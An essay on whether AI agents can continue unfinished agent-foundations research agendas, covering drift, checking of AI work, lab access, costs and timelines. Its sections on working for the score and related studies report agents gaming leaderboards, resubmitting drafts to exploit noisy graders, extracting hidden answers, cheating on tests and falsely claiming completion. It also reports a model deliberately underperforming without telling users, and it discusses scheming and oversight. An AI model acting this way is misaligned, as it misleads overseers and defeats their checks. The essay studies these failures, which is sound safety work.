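Rewarding AI for legible work carries a similar risk. Wen and colleagues can still understand their agents' ideas, and checking those ideas takes them far less time than coming up with them would. They expect this to change if training rewards only results, and suggest that "legibility training" could help. But an AI trained this way might learn to write an explanation that is simpler than what it actually did. In the August experiment, a monitor could compare each explanation with the code, which isn't possible for a philosophical argument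 because it has no code.

An agenda should still be clear, since an AI that can't follow the original will replace it with a simpler problem of its own. But the informal question should stay next to every formal version, with a note of what each version leaves out. Wentworth does something like this when he describes his preferred framework as an illustration rather than a requirement. He would accept any other framework that could represent the everyday world, but not one that assumes the agent can see all of it.

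## Steering the work after the handoff and checking what comes back

An AI can understand a clear agenda and still work on something else. An agenda is steerable if it directs an AI towards the intended question and lets people tell if the AI has strayed from that question. People need to be able to tell because an AI that has strayed usually keeps producing results, which may even be correct.

Leaving a question isn't always a mistake. Kosoy changed her goal after seeing that no agent could efficiently learn every environment, and she had good reason to. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) distinguishes changes like this, which rest on evidence, from drift. Its example of drift is an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of language models' reasoning and ends up working on benchmarks for prompts, although each step along the way looked reasonable. The paper proposes comparing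 each new step *q*ₜ with the original question *Q*, and raising an alarm if

sim(*q*ₜ, *Q*) < δ

Here sim measures how similar the two are, and δ is a threshold. After an alarm, someone still has to judge whether the evidence justified the change.

This would probably catch the agent that drifted to prompts. It would be much less useful for the agent structure problem, because an AI that quietly redefined "structure" in terms of behaviour would keep the agenda's vocabulary, and its work would look very similar to the original question. The check might also flag an AI with a real insight if that insight needed new vocabulary.

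### Working for the score

An AI can most easily drift from its research question when it has a score to pursue instead. In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact described three automated research runs in which this happened to different degrees. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how a program would score their work. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. They could also read one another's submissions and see a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

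To find out what an agent was trying to do, the team copied its conversation partway through and questioned the copy. They asked what its goal was and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. Another model then rated how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. An agent could lie in these interviews, but the team found them surprisingly informative.

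In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing items when shown only some. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone well. But the interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly against the hidden test. A third had decided that the remaining differences in score were mostly noise, and had made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

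This helps whenever the best submission counts. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical submissions will score about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

The second run was the most successful, by accident. The agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they couldn't raise it further, they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. A repeat run went much the same way.

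The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers are absorbing Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models scored the drafts inconsistently, giving the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents noticed this and began submitting identical drafts repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied their own draft. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored badly and went back to resubmitting theirs. They were following their original instructions, which told them to maximise the score.

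The team chose these runs as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents behave like this. The third task also fixed the conclusion in advance, which the team suspects made misrepresentation seem more acceptable. But a different model behaved the same way on that task, so the behaviour probably wasn't a fluke.

People reading the logs made opposite mistakes. The first researcher missed the gaming, while the researcher on the repeat of the third task dismissed the whole run, although the interviews revealed stretches of real work. After restarting with a fresh memory, one agent had begun analysing posts from the Alignment Forum, but it stopped when it lost first place. The team suspects that a researcher who already has an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for evidence that fits that impression.

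Anthropic's experiments give a better idea of how often agents cheat. Of the 1,601 methods in the August study, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent reran the same method to try for a better score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reported. That is reassuring, but the figure covers only cheating that a monitor detected, by agents that weren't trying very hard to hide it.

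In the April experiment, agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many training runs and extracted hidden answers from the scoring server. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. On the coding task, agents also ran the code to see whether it worked. This gave them correct labels but couldn't answer the research question of whether a weak teacher can train a strong student.

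*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes agents chasing similarly shallow rewards, and its prompts ask them to consider what the person who set the task intended. The writer of an agenda can state that intent directly. But in Arcadia's third run, the agents did their best work when the score had become useless, and their worst when it was noisy and they could still raise it. That is a warning to anyone who plans to automate agent foundations by having a model grade the theories.

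### Keeping the words and changing the work

Agents also change a task when it becomes difficult. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an agent's attempt to combine a particular kind of world model with a method of searching possible plans. After its training run hit a time limit with 1% of the steps done, the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. In other cases too, agents mistook slow training for an error and dropped the new idea to get code that ran, though the code still looked roughly like the intended project.

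*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found another cause in two case studies. Over long runs, the software condensed the agents' earlier work to fit the model's limited memory, and the agents lost track of instructions. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, but the agents also struggled to find a new approach after experiments refuted those hypotheses.

Newer models handle long tasks better, so these failures may be rarer now. They would also be easier to catch than similar failures in theoretical work, because anyone who reads the code can see that it lacks a planning component. If an AI can't prove a theorem about agents that are part of their world, it might add an assumption that separates the agent from its world and put it in the fourth of twelve definitions. The term "embedded agent" would still appear in the abstract. OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem,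 which was slightly too weak, shows how small a change in wording can weaken a result.

The agenda can list which assumptions the AI may add and which would turn the problem into a different one. The AI should reread that list at the start of every session and note beside each result which assumptions it has added.

### Wrong without anyone lying

An AI might stay on the question and return an answer that is persuasive but false. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI even if no AI is trying to mislead them. Their argument has five main premises:

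1. Automated alignment research should produce a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim.
2. Some of the tasks involved are fuzzy, and people's judgement on them is systematically flawed.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that people don't notice, whether people or AIs trained on human feedback do it.
4. Errors in AI research will be harder to notice than errors in human research.
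5. People can't safely deploy the AI and wait to see whether the assessment was wrong.

The second premise covers only some fuzzy tasks. People reliably recognise a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what one looks like. It is much harder to judge how far the result of an honesty test on today's model applies to a far more capable successor. Nobody can safely give the successor a real chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers test something else and must judge how relevant the result is. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research among these hard-to-judge tasks.

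As evidence for the third premise, they cite tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Those models are no longer the latest. The figures show that AIs produce misleading work, but because the testers caught these errors, they don't measure how much of it people miss.

The fourth premise is plausible because training on human approval doesn't remove errors that reviewers miss. Some may be much subtler than a revealing file name. Models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a model might recognise an AI-written test as a test from signs that no human reviewer would think to check. AIs may also invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect every later project that tried to improve the measure. Deliberately poor work by an AI would make these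 problems worse, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

On the fifth premise, Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment with physics. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. A mistaken belief that an AI is safe could do irreversible harm before anyone corrected it.

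### Ten papers with one mistake

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper in it is competent. Suppose people think an AI is as likely to be scheming as not, and then read ten papers with favourable results, each of which is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

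Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption about how models work, and that there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, the papers would have come out favourable anyway. The odds of scheming become

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101 to 1

which is a probability of about 9%. Another ninety papers with the same assumption would leave it at 9%.

Copies of one AI share training and blind spots, so they are particularly likely to make the same assumptions. The people who review their work have biases in common too.

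Discounting each piece of AI research doesn't correct a mistake shared across all of it. A reader of the paper objected that people know AI research is unreliable and already discount it, so the main harm is wasted effort, and a million AI papers would perhaps change people's minds as much as a few thousand human ones. That may well describe careful readers. But if readers halve the weight of each of the ten papers, by using odds of √2 instead of 2, they will put the probability of scheming at 3%, and ten more papers will bring them back to 0.1%.

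The argument is about safety assessments, while an agent foundations agenda aims to produce a theory. But someone will eventually use that theory to argue that an AI is safe. A wrong theory of agency could be the assumption that ten later papers share.

### More than anyone can read

People may stop understanding AI research because there is too much of it, well before any of it becomes too difficult. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) warns that this is already happening in AI companies. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

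Arcadia's agents also made their work harder to follow by developing a private jargon. Late in the second run, one of them announced a result that "completes the keying x meta 2x2". In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), people found it hard to tell which of the agents' approaches had advanced and which had failed, even though the proofs were machine-checked. Some apparent progress didn't survive scrutiny. The agent's own list of approaches, with the status of each, helped people reconstruct what had happened. An agenda could require such a list, although whether this improves the research is untested.

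Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select important pieces of work and question the people responsible for them, as examiners do at a thesis defence. The team may not use AI during the meeting. At least one member must thoroughly understand the design and how the work was done, and the team must be familiar with the main findings, but nobody has to explain a model's behaviour better than the field as a whole can. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work and anything that depends on it until it has fixed the problem.

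Alpöge would have failed such an audit on the Riemann hypothesis, but the rule seems sensible for a theory that no computer can check. It keeps people from relying on work nobody understands, though everyone on the team could still understand and believe a mistaken argument.

Another proposal, from Bowkis and colleagues, is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the rest, and the better its predictions, the better the condensation. People would then have much less to review. But a mistake shared across the original research would also appear in a perfect condensation.

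### Judging the work or the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes checking an output from checking the process that produced it. To check a string theory textbook, one can work through its claims or find out who wrote and reviewed it. People usually do some of both. A detective may believe a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence because a superintelligence could invent it.

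This is one reason an AI's research needs closer checking than a colleague's. A researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and can concentrate on honest mistakes, but that evidence is harder to get with an AI.

Carlsmith groups research by how people can check it. For some work, they just see whether a number went up. In mathematics and most sciences, they can use proofs or experiments, and their record is fairly good. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His main example is philosophy, with its long disagreements. He doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

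He does count *Logical Induction*, the diamond problem and attempts to formalise agency, which covers much of what Nesov wanted to defend. Parts of this work are easier to check than you'd expect from the label. *Logical Induction* has proofs, and people could judge its definition against 17 properties that researchers had collected beforehand.

When people can't check an output, they can study how the AI behaves on work they can check. For example, if they can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on level 3. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that an AI which had learned to write what looks right to people would also pass at level 2. In the diamond problem, a reporter that says what a person would believe passes its training for the same reason.

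Carlsmith suggests testing the checking methods themselves, for instance by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people with AI help find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a similar blind test for safety researchers, though its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. Such tests would be useful, but people would presumably plant the kinds of mistakes humans make, and the mistakes to worry about are those nobody would think to plant.

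An AI can also leave something out. Another of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper lacks a key idea, but has nothing to check when the AI says that nothing is missing. This matters a great deal for agent foundations, where progress has often come from someone noticing a case that a definition got wrong.

### Tests that exist before the answer

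An unfinished agenda can make checking easier if it contains cases that an answer must get right. A reviewer who receives a 300-page theory of decisions can check what it recommends in the banknote or security guard case. That takes perhaps an afternoon and could rule out a bad theory without anyone reading it all.

The best evidence that committing in advance helps comes from robotics. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a system that studied how a four-legged robot can learn to cross obstacles. To prevent the drift seen in an earlier version, agents had to write down a prediction and the result that would refute it before each experiment, and they couldn't change either afterwards. The agents then refuted about three-quarters of their own hypotheses.

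The researchers ran this system twice, with and without the program that represents one researcher's taste. Neither run drifted, so the fixed predictions seem to have kept the agents on track. Only the agents with the program explored ways of adapting a controller after training had finished, so the program seems to have influenced their direction. It didn't improve the best score, which came from a controller trained in the run without it.

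This is roughly how one hopes an agenda will work, but it is thin evidence. There was only one run of each kind, and the robots also had a score. Both runs used fixed predictions, so the claim that fixed predictions stopped the drift depends on a comparison with the older system, which differed in other ways too.

Once an AI has seen the test cases, it can build a theory around them. For example, it might add one special clause for banknotes and another for security guards. Wen and colleagues recommend trying automated researchers' ideas on entirely new datasets for much the same reason. The person overseeing an agenda should therefore keep a few test cases out of the version the AI reads, even though the AI needs nearly everything else in the agenda. Holding one back is a real sacrifice in agent foundations, where a good counterexample can take years to find.

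An agenda can also make checking harder. It directs AI towards conceptual questions when the same AI could have been working on something people can test. It can make errors more correlated too, since a thousand copies that start from one agenda will all share its framework. If the framework is wrong, their agreement means very little. Giving some copies a rival agenda would help, provided the two agendas don't rest on the same assumption.

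How much harm this does depends on how people use the answers. An AI's wrong theory of agency wastes time if people treat it as a suggestion for further work, but it could be disastrous if they use it to justify deploying a more powerful AI. But companies that want to deploy such an AI have to make conceptual judgements about its safety with or without an agenda. Choosing what to study is one of the hard-to-supervise tasks, and an agenda lets people do more of it themselves, though it helps them much less in deciding whether the final answer is true.

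Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure some of this. Researchers would take a finished project that is too recent for a model to have learned about, give agents its early notes and code, and compare how well agents and people continue it. If some agents received the full notes and others only the question, the difference in their performance would measure fairly directly what an unfinished agenda adds. The experiment requires finished projects with results that experts accept, and agent foundations has few.

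## Who would run the agenda, and what writing it costs

An AI will continue an agenda only if somebody gives it the agenda and pays for the computing. In the most upvoted reply to Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic assumed that this would happen inside the companies that build frontier AI. Their leaders would choose what the agents study, or leave the choice to the agents. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, the agents probably won't pursue it, and the work of preparing it will be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should put much of their effort into being credible and agreeing on how their work would make AI safer.

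The agents might still pursue an unpopular agenda if they persuade the leaders of its value, or if they have enough freedom not to need permission. Jurkovic also expected a period when agents do research well but manage it badly, and companies hire human experts to supervise them. People with recognised credentials or good relations with the companies would get those jobs.

John Wentworth thought this was wrong because lab leaders wouldn't decide much. No lab had a lasting lead, and none kept its best work private for long. As long as one lab kept selling a model close to the best, researchers elsewhere could run their own agendas on it, as they already could in 2025. He advised researchers to learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to convince lab leaders.

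Lucas Teixeira replied that the labs do have an advantage in computing power. Once AI can automate research, he argued, they will keep more of that power for themselves and sell less. Outsiders' research would still speed up, but that wouldn't help if dangerous AI arrived before their theory was ready. Wentworth answered that building models and using them are different skills, so at least some labs should find it profitable to keep selling. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back.

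Thane Ruthenis thought labs might stop selling their best models to the general public. A model that is very good at hacking could bring its maker enough lawsuits and political pressure to make selling it unprofitable. A lab might also earn more by using its model to start its own businesses, though another commenter, Petropolitan, doubted that technology executives understand other industries well enough. Or it might sell only to large, vetted customers. Ruthenis added that if progress sped up, being 90 days behind the leader could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

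### What outsiders could use in 2026

Ruthenis was right about vetting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI was vetting security researchers in much the same way. On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group.

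Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from both, including those who work at Anthropic. The company complied by switching the models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time. The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day. Jurkovic and Wentworth had argued about how much lab leaders would decide, but a government made this decision. Still, anyone running an agenda on Fable 5 could have continued on one of Anthropic's older models or a rival's, which fits Wentworth's view that one seller is enough.

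Public releases continued. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI's new model went to selected organisations on 3 September and would reach ordinary customers within days. People who can't buy the latest model could fall back on models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, have been published. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of their frontier models. Nobody can switch off a copy that someone has downloaded, but Ruthenis thought such releases might become rarer and lag further behind.

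Safeguards can also get in the way of research. At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and agreed to make the limits visible after critics objected. A hidden limit would be particularly bad for a handoff, because if the agent made no progress, the author couldn't tell whether the agenda or the safeguard was the reason.

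The limits were meant for work such as building systems to train large models, which agent foundations hardly ever involves. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that many alignment agendas are hard to separate clearly from that work, and that Anthropic's filters have often blocked harmless requests. A researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, found that Fable blocked conceptual work "reasonably often" during about five days of use. This is one person's experience, but an agent foundations agenda would require the same kind of work.

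That researcher was commenting on *Model access for third-parties*, a late June 2026 essay whose author wants outside safety groups, including theoretical ones, to have the same models as lab employees. A few outsiders have had special access. Ryan Greenblatt had employee-level access at Anthropic in 2024, and METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards. But they were studying the models, whereas running an agenda means using a model to do the research, often for weeks.

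Good relations with a lab don't guarantee access either. Anthropic has reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested its earlier models (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). One commenter on the access essay warned that labs might eventually restrict their best models to a small group of employees. In that case, a theorist who befriended the safety team, as Jurkovic advises, could find that the team has no access.

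### How much a three-month delay matters

The larger gap is between the models that labs sell and the ones they keep for themselves. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it had only just begun to release. The access essay predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and uses a forecast to show how much this could matter. The figures below are how many times faster software research would go with AI than without it.

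| Date in the forecast | Lab's best model | Model from three months earlier | Model from six months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The author thinks the table exaggerates the gap for outside groups, since AI will probably speed up their work less than it speeds up software. The gap also matters less than it appears to for somebody with one agenda to finish. An outsider who is always three months behind the lab will get the lab's February model in May. With equal computing power, the outsider would therefore get each result about three months after the lab could have, even when the lab is working twenty times faster.

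As Teixeira pointed out, whether three months is too long depends on what else happens in that time. If the critical period for alignment work lasts 6 to 12 months, as some forecasters expect, the delay uses up a quarter to half of it. And if a lab never releases a model, outsiders don't catch up at all. The author thought labs would more likely than not keep superhuman AI researchers to themselves until they had superintelligence. Another commenter found it hard to see how the companies would keep their revenue growing if they stopped releasing better models.

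### From $18,000 to several million dollars

The April experiment by Wen and colleagues cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, and is the best guide to the cost of a modest automated study. At that rate, the limit of 5,000 agent-hours in the sample agenda on agent structure would come to $110,000, which is a lot for one person but ordinary for a research grant. Theoretical work needs less computing for experiments, though newer models may cost more to run.

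Mathematical results have cost anywhere from less than that to several hundred times as much. Willison reports that OpenAI spent under $2,000, at public prices, on each of its ten proofs from the summer, and notes that it didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. According to Axios, OpenAI executives told reporters that the Navier–Stokes result cost "millions of dollars".

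OpenAI's written account has no dollar figure, but it has token counts that allow a rough check. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens while solving the problem. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, $50 per million, that would be

130,000 million ÷ 1 million × $50 = $6.5 million

The effort used 300 billion tokens across all its problems, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million. Neither figure includes the text the agents read, and OpenAI's cost for running an unreleased model could be higher or lower than the price it charges for a released one. But a cost in the millions is clearly about right. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* concludes that only organisations that can spend this much will be able to reproduce such results.

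People with less money had still come close. Buckmaster and Alpöge got their Euler result with Claude and with Codex, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Willison. Alpöge works at Anthropic and may have had models that weren't publicly available, so this isn't a clean test of what outsiders can do, but his job gave him no special access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product. OpenAI then finished the harder problem within days, using a better model and thousands of agents. Wentworth was right that people outside a lab can prompt a good model with their own research programme, and Teixeira was right that a lab can go much faster when it wants to.

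For an agenda without a score, people's time to read what agents write may run out before the money for agents does. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers in their August experiment $150 an hour. If a person at that rate needs ten minutes to assess an hour of an agent's work, the assessment costs $25 and the agent's hour costs $22. A new theory of decisions would probably take longer to assess. This supports Wentworth's doubt that computing power will be the main constraint, at least for the theory Nesov had in mind.

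Jurkovic's worry is most serious for work on the largest scale. The Millennium problems that OpenAI's staff chose were famous, and a proof checker could verify a solution. An agenda in agent foundations has neither advantage, so a lab is unlikely to put 10,000 agents on it just because it is well written. If only a lab could run it, the chance of anyone taking it up might fall below 10%. In the earlier invented example, a 10% chance was already too low to justify writing the agenda, even to help an AI with poor judgement. The author of an unfashionable agenda should therefore make it useful with a commercially available model and a budget that a small foundation can afford.

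### What else the author could be doing

Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a future AI is probably better off with half a paper on decision theory than with nothing. He asked how much better off, and what researchers would give up to write it. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research less useful by "probably a factor of 10".

He didn't explain the figure, but suppose it is right. Take a theory that would be worth 100 if people had time to finish it, and a researcher who sees a 10% chance of that. Without a handoff, the work is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 in expectation. If it is also worth 10 on short timelines because an AI may continue it, the total is

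0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

So even on Charbel-Raphaël's figure, the prospect of a handoff nearly doubles the value of the work. His figure contradicts the claim in the title of Nesov's post that short timelines don't devalue such research, but in the post Nesov argues only that prioritising such research can still be reasonable.

Whether 19 is enough depends on what else people could do with the time they spend on deep theory, such as aligning, interpreting or monitoring the models people use now, or working on governance and policy. Charbel-Raphaël was highly sceptical that the theory was worth more than these.

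The best reply is that researchers may be less useful if they switch to other work. Someone who has thought about logical uncertainty for ten years may be mediocre at building monitoring systems. AI has also become good at some of the near-term work. The agents in August beat experienced researchers' untested ideas for fixing well-defined faults, at about $4 an hour, so one more person proposing such fixes adds less than in 2025. Neither point applies to a theorist who would be good at policy work, where nobody has shown that agents can replace people.

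The time required also depends on whether the author has to do the research or only write it up. Writing up ten years of private thought might take a month, while developing a new theory to hand over could take all the time left before the handoff. Charbel-Raphaël's objection is strong against recruiting newcomers into slow theory on short timelines, but much weaker against asking people already working on such theory to write down what they know.

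### Who should work on the vague problems

Wen and colleagues also start from a shortage of researchers. They write that every hour someone spends on a well-specified problem is one not spent on "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". They would give the well-specified problems to AI and keep the vague ones for people, whereas Nesov wanted people to prepare vague problems so that AI could take them over.

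For the next year or so, the two proposals don't conflict, since both would have people work on vague problems, and each helps the other. If AI takes over the well-specified work, theorists give up less by staying with theory. And when theorists make a vague question precise, as *Logical Induction* did for beliefs about unproved mathematics, they produce a new problem of the kind Wen and colleagues want to hand over to AI.

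They do differ over what to do with problems that stay vague. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let AI work on problems no computer can score. They think the bottleneck in alignment research is becoming evaluation design, meaning the choice of metrics, data and models that agents can improve on without overfitting. That takes a lot of human judgement too, and a badly chosen benchmark made the August agents' work almost useless. Somebody good at making vague aims precise could spend the next six months on a benchmark for hidden reasoning or on an agenda about what an agent is, so the two compete for the same person's time.

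Which is better depends on whether the supervision research succeeds. If people learn to train AI reliably on work they can't score, the AI will probably need less help with agent foundations, and the benchmark will have been the better choice. If they don't, more of the conceptual direction will have to come from people. One person probably has to choose which outcome to prepare for, though a field can prepare for both.

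### Which timelines to plan for

Forethought's analysis asks when effort does the most good, setting aside how likely each timeline is. It compares the full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For work that reduces the risk of AI taking control, it multiplies two numbers:

impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

The second number is easy to forget. Two people at Forethought, Mia and Will, each estimated it, with 1 standing for a nearly ideal future:

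| Full automation by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

They thought a very early date would make it more likely that a handful of people seize power, while a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth most if automation comes in 2035. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point if automation comes in 2035, or by 1.4 points if it comes in 2027. Mia's numbers favor focusing on 2027 (0.29, versus 0.27 for 2035), while Will's favor 2035 (0.068, versus 0.062 for 2027).

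Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately would achieve enough extra on short timelines to justify prioritizing them. Funders should plan for dates nearer 2035, because they can't spend large sums well quickly. The estimates are very rough, and Mia and Will say they might have ranked the timelines differently on another day.

This gives Charbel-Raphaël some support, since Forethought expects strategies that take a long time to produce results to be most valuable on longer timelines. It doesn't consider Nesov's point that AI could shorten the wait. But its account of the three scenarios suggests that an unfinished agenda isn't most useful on the shortest timeline, because the agenda needs a period when AI can continue the work and people can still direct it. If automation comes by the end of 2027, Forethought expects little time to use controllable AI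 workers before superintelligence arrives. A later date would probably bring slower progress and more time to use them.

Forethought also notes that on slower timelines, a funder could hire as many AI researchers as it could pay for, without having to find and train them. The funder would then need well-described work to give them. A stock of agendas would be easier to pay for in 2035 than it is now. Getting a leading lab to adopt one may be harder, though, because Forethought expects the AI safety community to have less influence over the leading projects as time passes and governments get involved.

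### Problems that outlast alignment

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, goes further than Charbel-Raphaël and argues that direct research is the wrong response to the existential problems that would remain even after people had solved alignment. His eight examples include the welfare of AI systems, malevolent actors and the possibility that humanity is mistaken about ethics. If transformative AI arrives within a decade, he doesn't expect research to solve these problems, because philosophers have made very little progress on comparable questions in 300 years.

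Dickens's other reason is that there are so many problems. Suppose there are eight independent problems, people have a 50% chance of solving each in time, and the future goes badly if they miss even one. The chance of solving all eight is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. A research programme that raises the chance for one problem to 90% raises the chance of solving all eight to only 0.7%. The numbers are invented, and one commenter thought that most of the problems were soluble, some of them through governance. But if Dickens is right that each problem could be catastrophic, he has a good reason to prefer measures that help with all of them.

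Dickens considers four such measures:

1. Study which approaches would help with all the problems.
2. Pause frontier AI development until people know how to solve them.
3. Build human-level AI, use it to work on them, and probably pause before superintelligence.
4. Find out how to make a superintelligence likely to solve them itself.

Dickens favours the pause, though he doubts whether anyone can achieve it. The third measure is closest to Nesov's proposal, and Dickens's objection to it applies to both. He expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so by default an intelligence explosion would come before the philosophical answers. Training AI to do better at philosophy is hard because people can't grade the best work. Dickens writes that experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether Kant is better than Hume.

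Agent foundations research is slow and hard to judge, like the work Dickens discusses, though his essay doesn't directly cover it because it is mostly part of alignment. Dickens asks people who write research agendas to defend the assumption that research is the answer, and to say what they would do if time is short. Nesov's post offers such a defence, but it works only if there is a period when AI can do philosophy and people are still in charge. A successful pause could create that period, and it would also give human researchers more time, making slow research more valuable even without AI's help. The pause Dickens prefers is therefore more compatible with writing an unfinished agenda than his title suggests, although a person with one spare year still has to choose between campaigning for the pause and writing the agenda.

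Finding organisations to run the agenda could be a problem here too. A commenter on the essay pointed out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and other scholars to work on such questions, but none had. Organisations that won't pay people to study a subject may not pay for agents to study it either, even if agents are much cheaper.

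### Entrenching a bad idea

Even an agenda that took no effort to write could do harm if it steered research in the wrong direction, as Charbel-Raphaël feared that work in agent foundations might. But an AI that receives no agenda has probably still learned the published papers in training, and the August agents stuck closely to published methods. If theorists have since found faults in those papers and not published them, the AI will start from the faulty versions. Withholding corrections like the note Kosoy added about her false conjecture can therefore entrench an old mistake more than a new agenda would.

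This reply doesn't work for a subject with no literature, where the first agenda may determine almost everything the agents try. Charbel-Raphaël's advice to give AI less guidance, perhaps only on methods or verification, is good in that situation. An author could begin with the cases that any answer must get right, such as the choice between two banknotes. These cases would rule out bad answers while leaving the AI free to choose which kind of theory to build. The author could keep the favoured theory in a separate document.

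At April's prices, people could also afford to test whether the agenda's theory holds the agents back. Ten studies of that size would cost about $180,000. Five teams of agents could receive the whole agenda and five only its test cases, and reviewers who didn't know which teams had received which could compare the results. If the teams with the whole agenda all produced variations on the author's theory and the others found something better, the author would learn that the theory was holding the agents back. Reviewers' judgement of such work is unreliable, but this test would still be much better than giving every agent the same framework without checking its effect.

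### An argument theorists would like to believe

Charbel-Raphaël also asked whether the argument was motivated reasoning. People who have spent years on slow theory would welcome a reason to think it is still worthwhile despite short timelines. He said this meant the argument needed an objective assessment, not that it was wrong.

The motive matters mainly for estimates that only specialists can make, above all how much an agenda would improve on what the AI would have done anyway. Anyone can check other parts of the argument, such as whether agents can continue work that people began. For $440, a theorist could get some evidence on the improvement by giving a current model the bare question, without any of their unpublished notes, and letting it work for 20 hours at $22 an hour. If the model arrives at the same definitions and objections the theorist planned to write up, the agenda isn't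 worth much. Someone with no stake in the field should compare the two, since the theorist may be tempted to judge the model's version shallow.

Theorists who expected to finish the work themselves could keep their notes private, pursue one favourite approach and publish when they had a theorem. Planning for a handoff involves tasks that most researchers enjoy less, such as recording failures, describing rival approaches fairly and learning to supervise agents. If a theorist accepts Nesov's argument and carries on exactly as before, Charbel-Raphaël's suspicion is probably justified.
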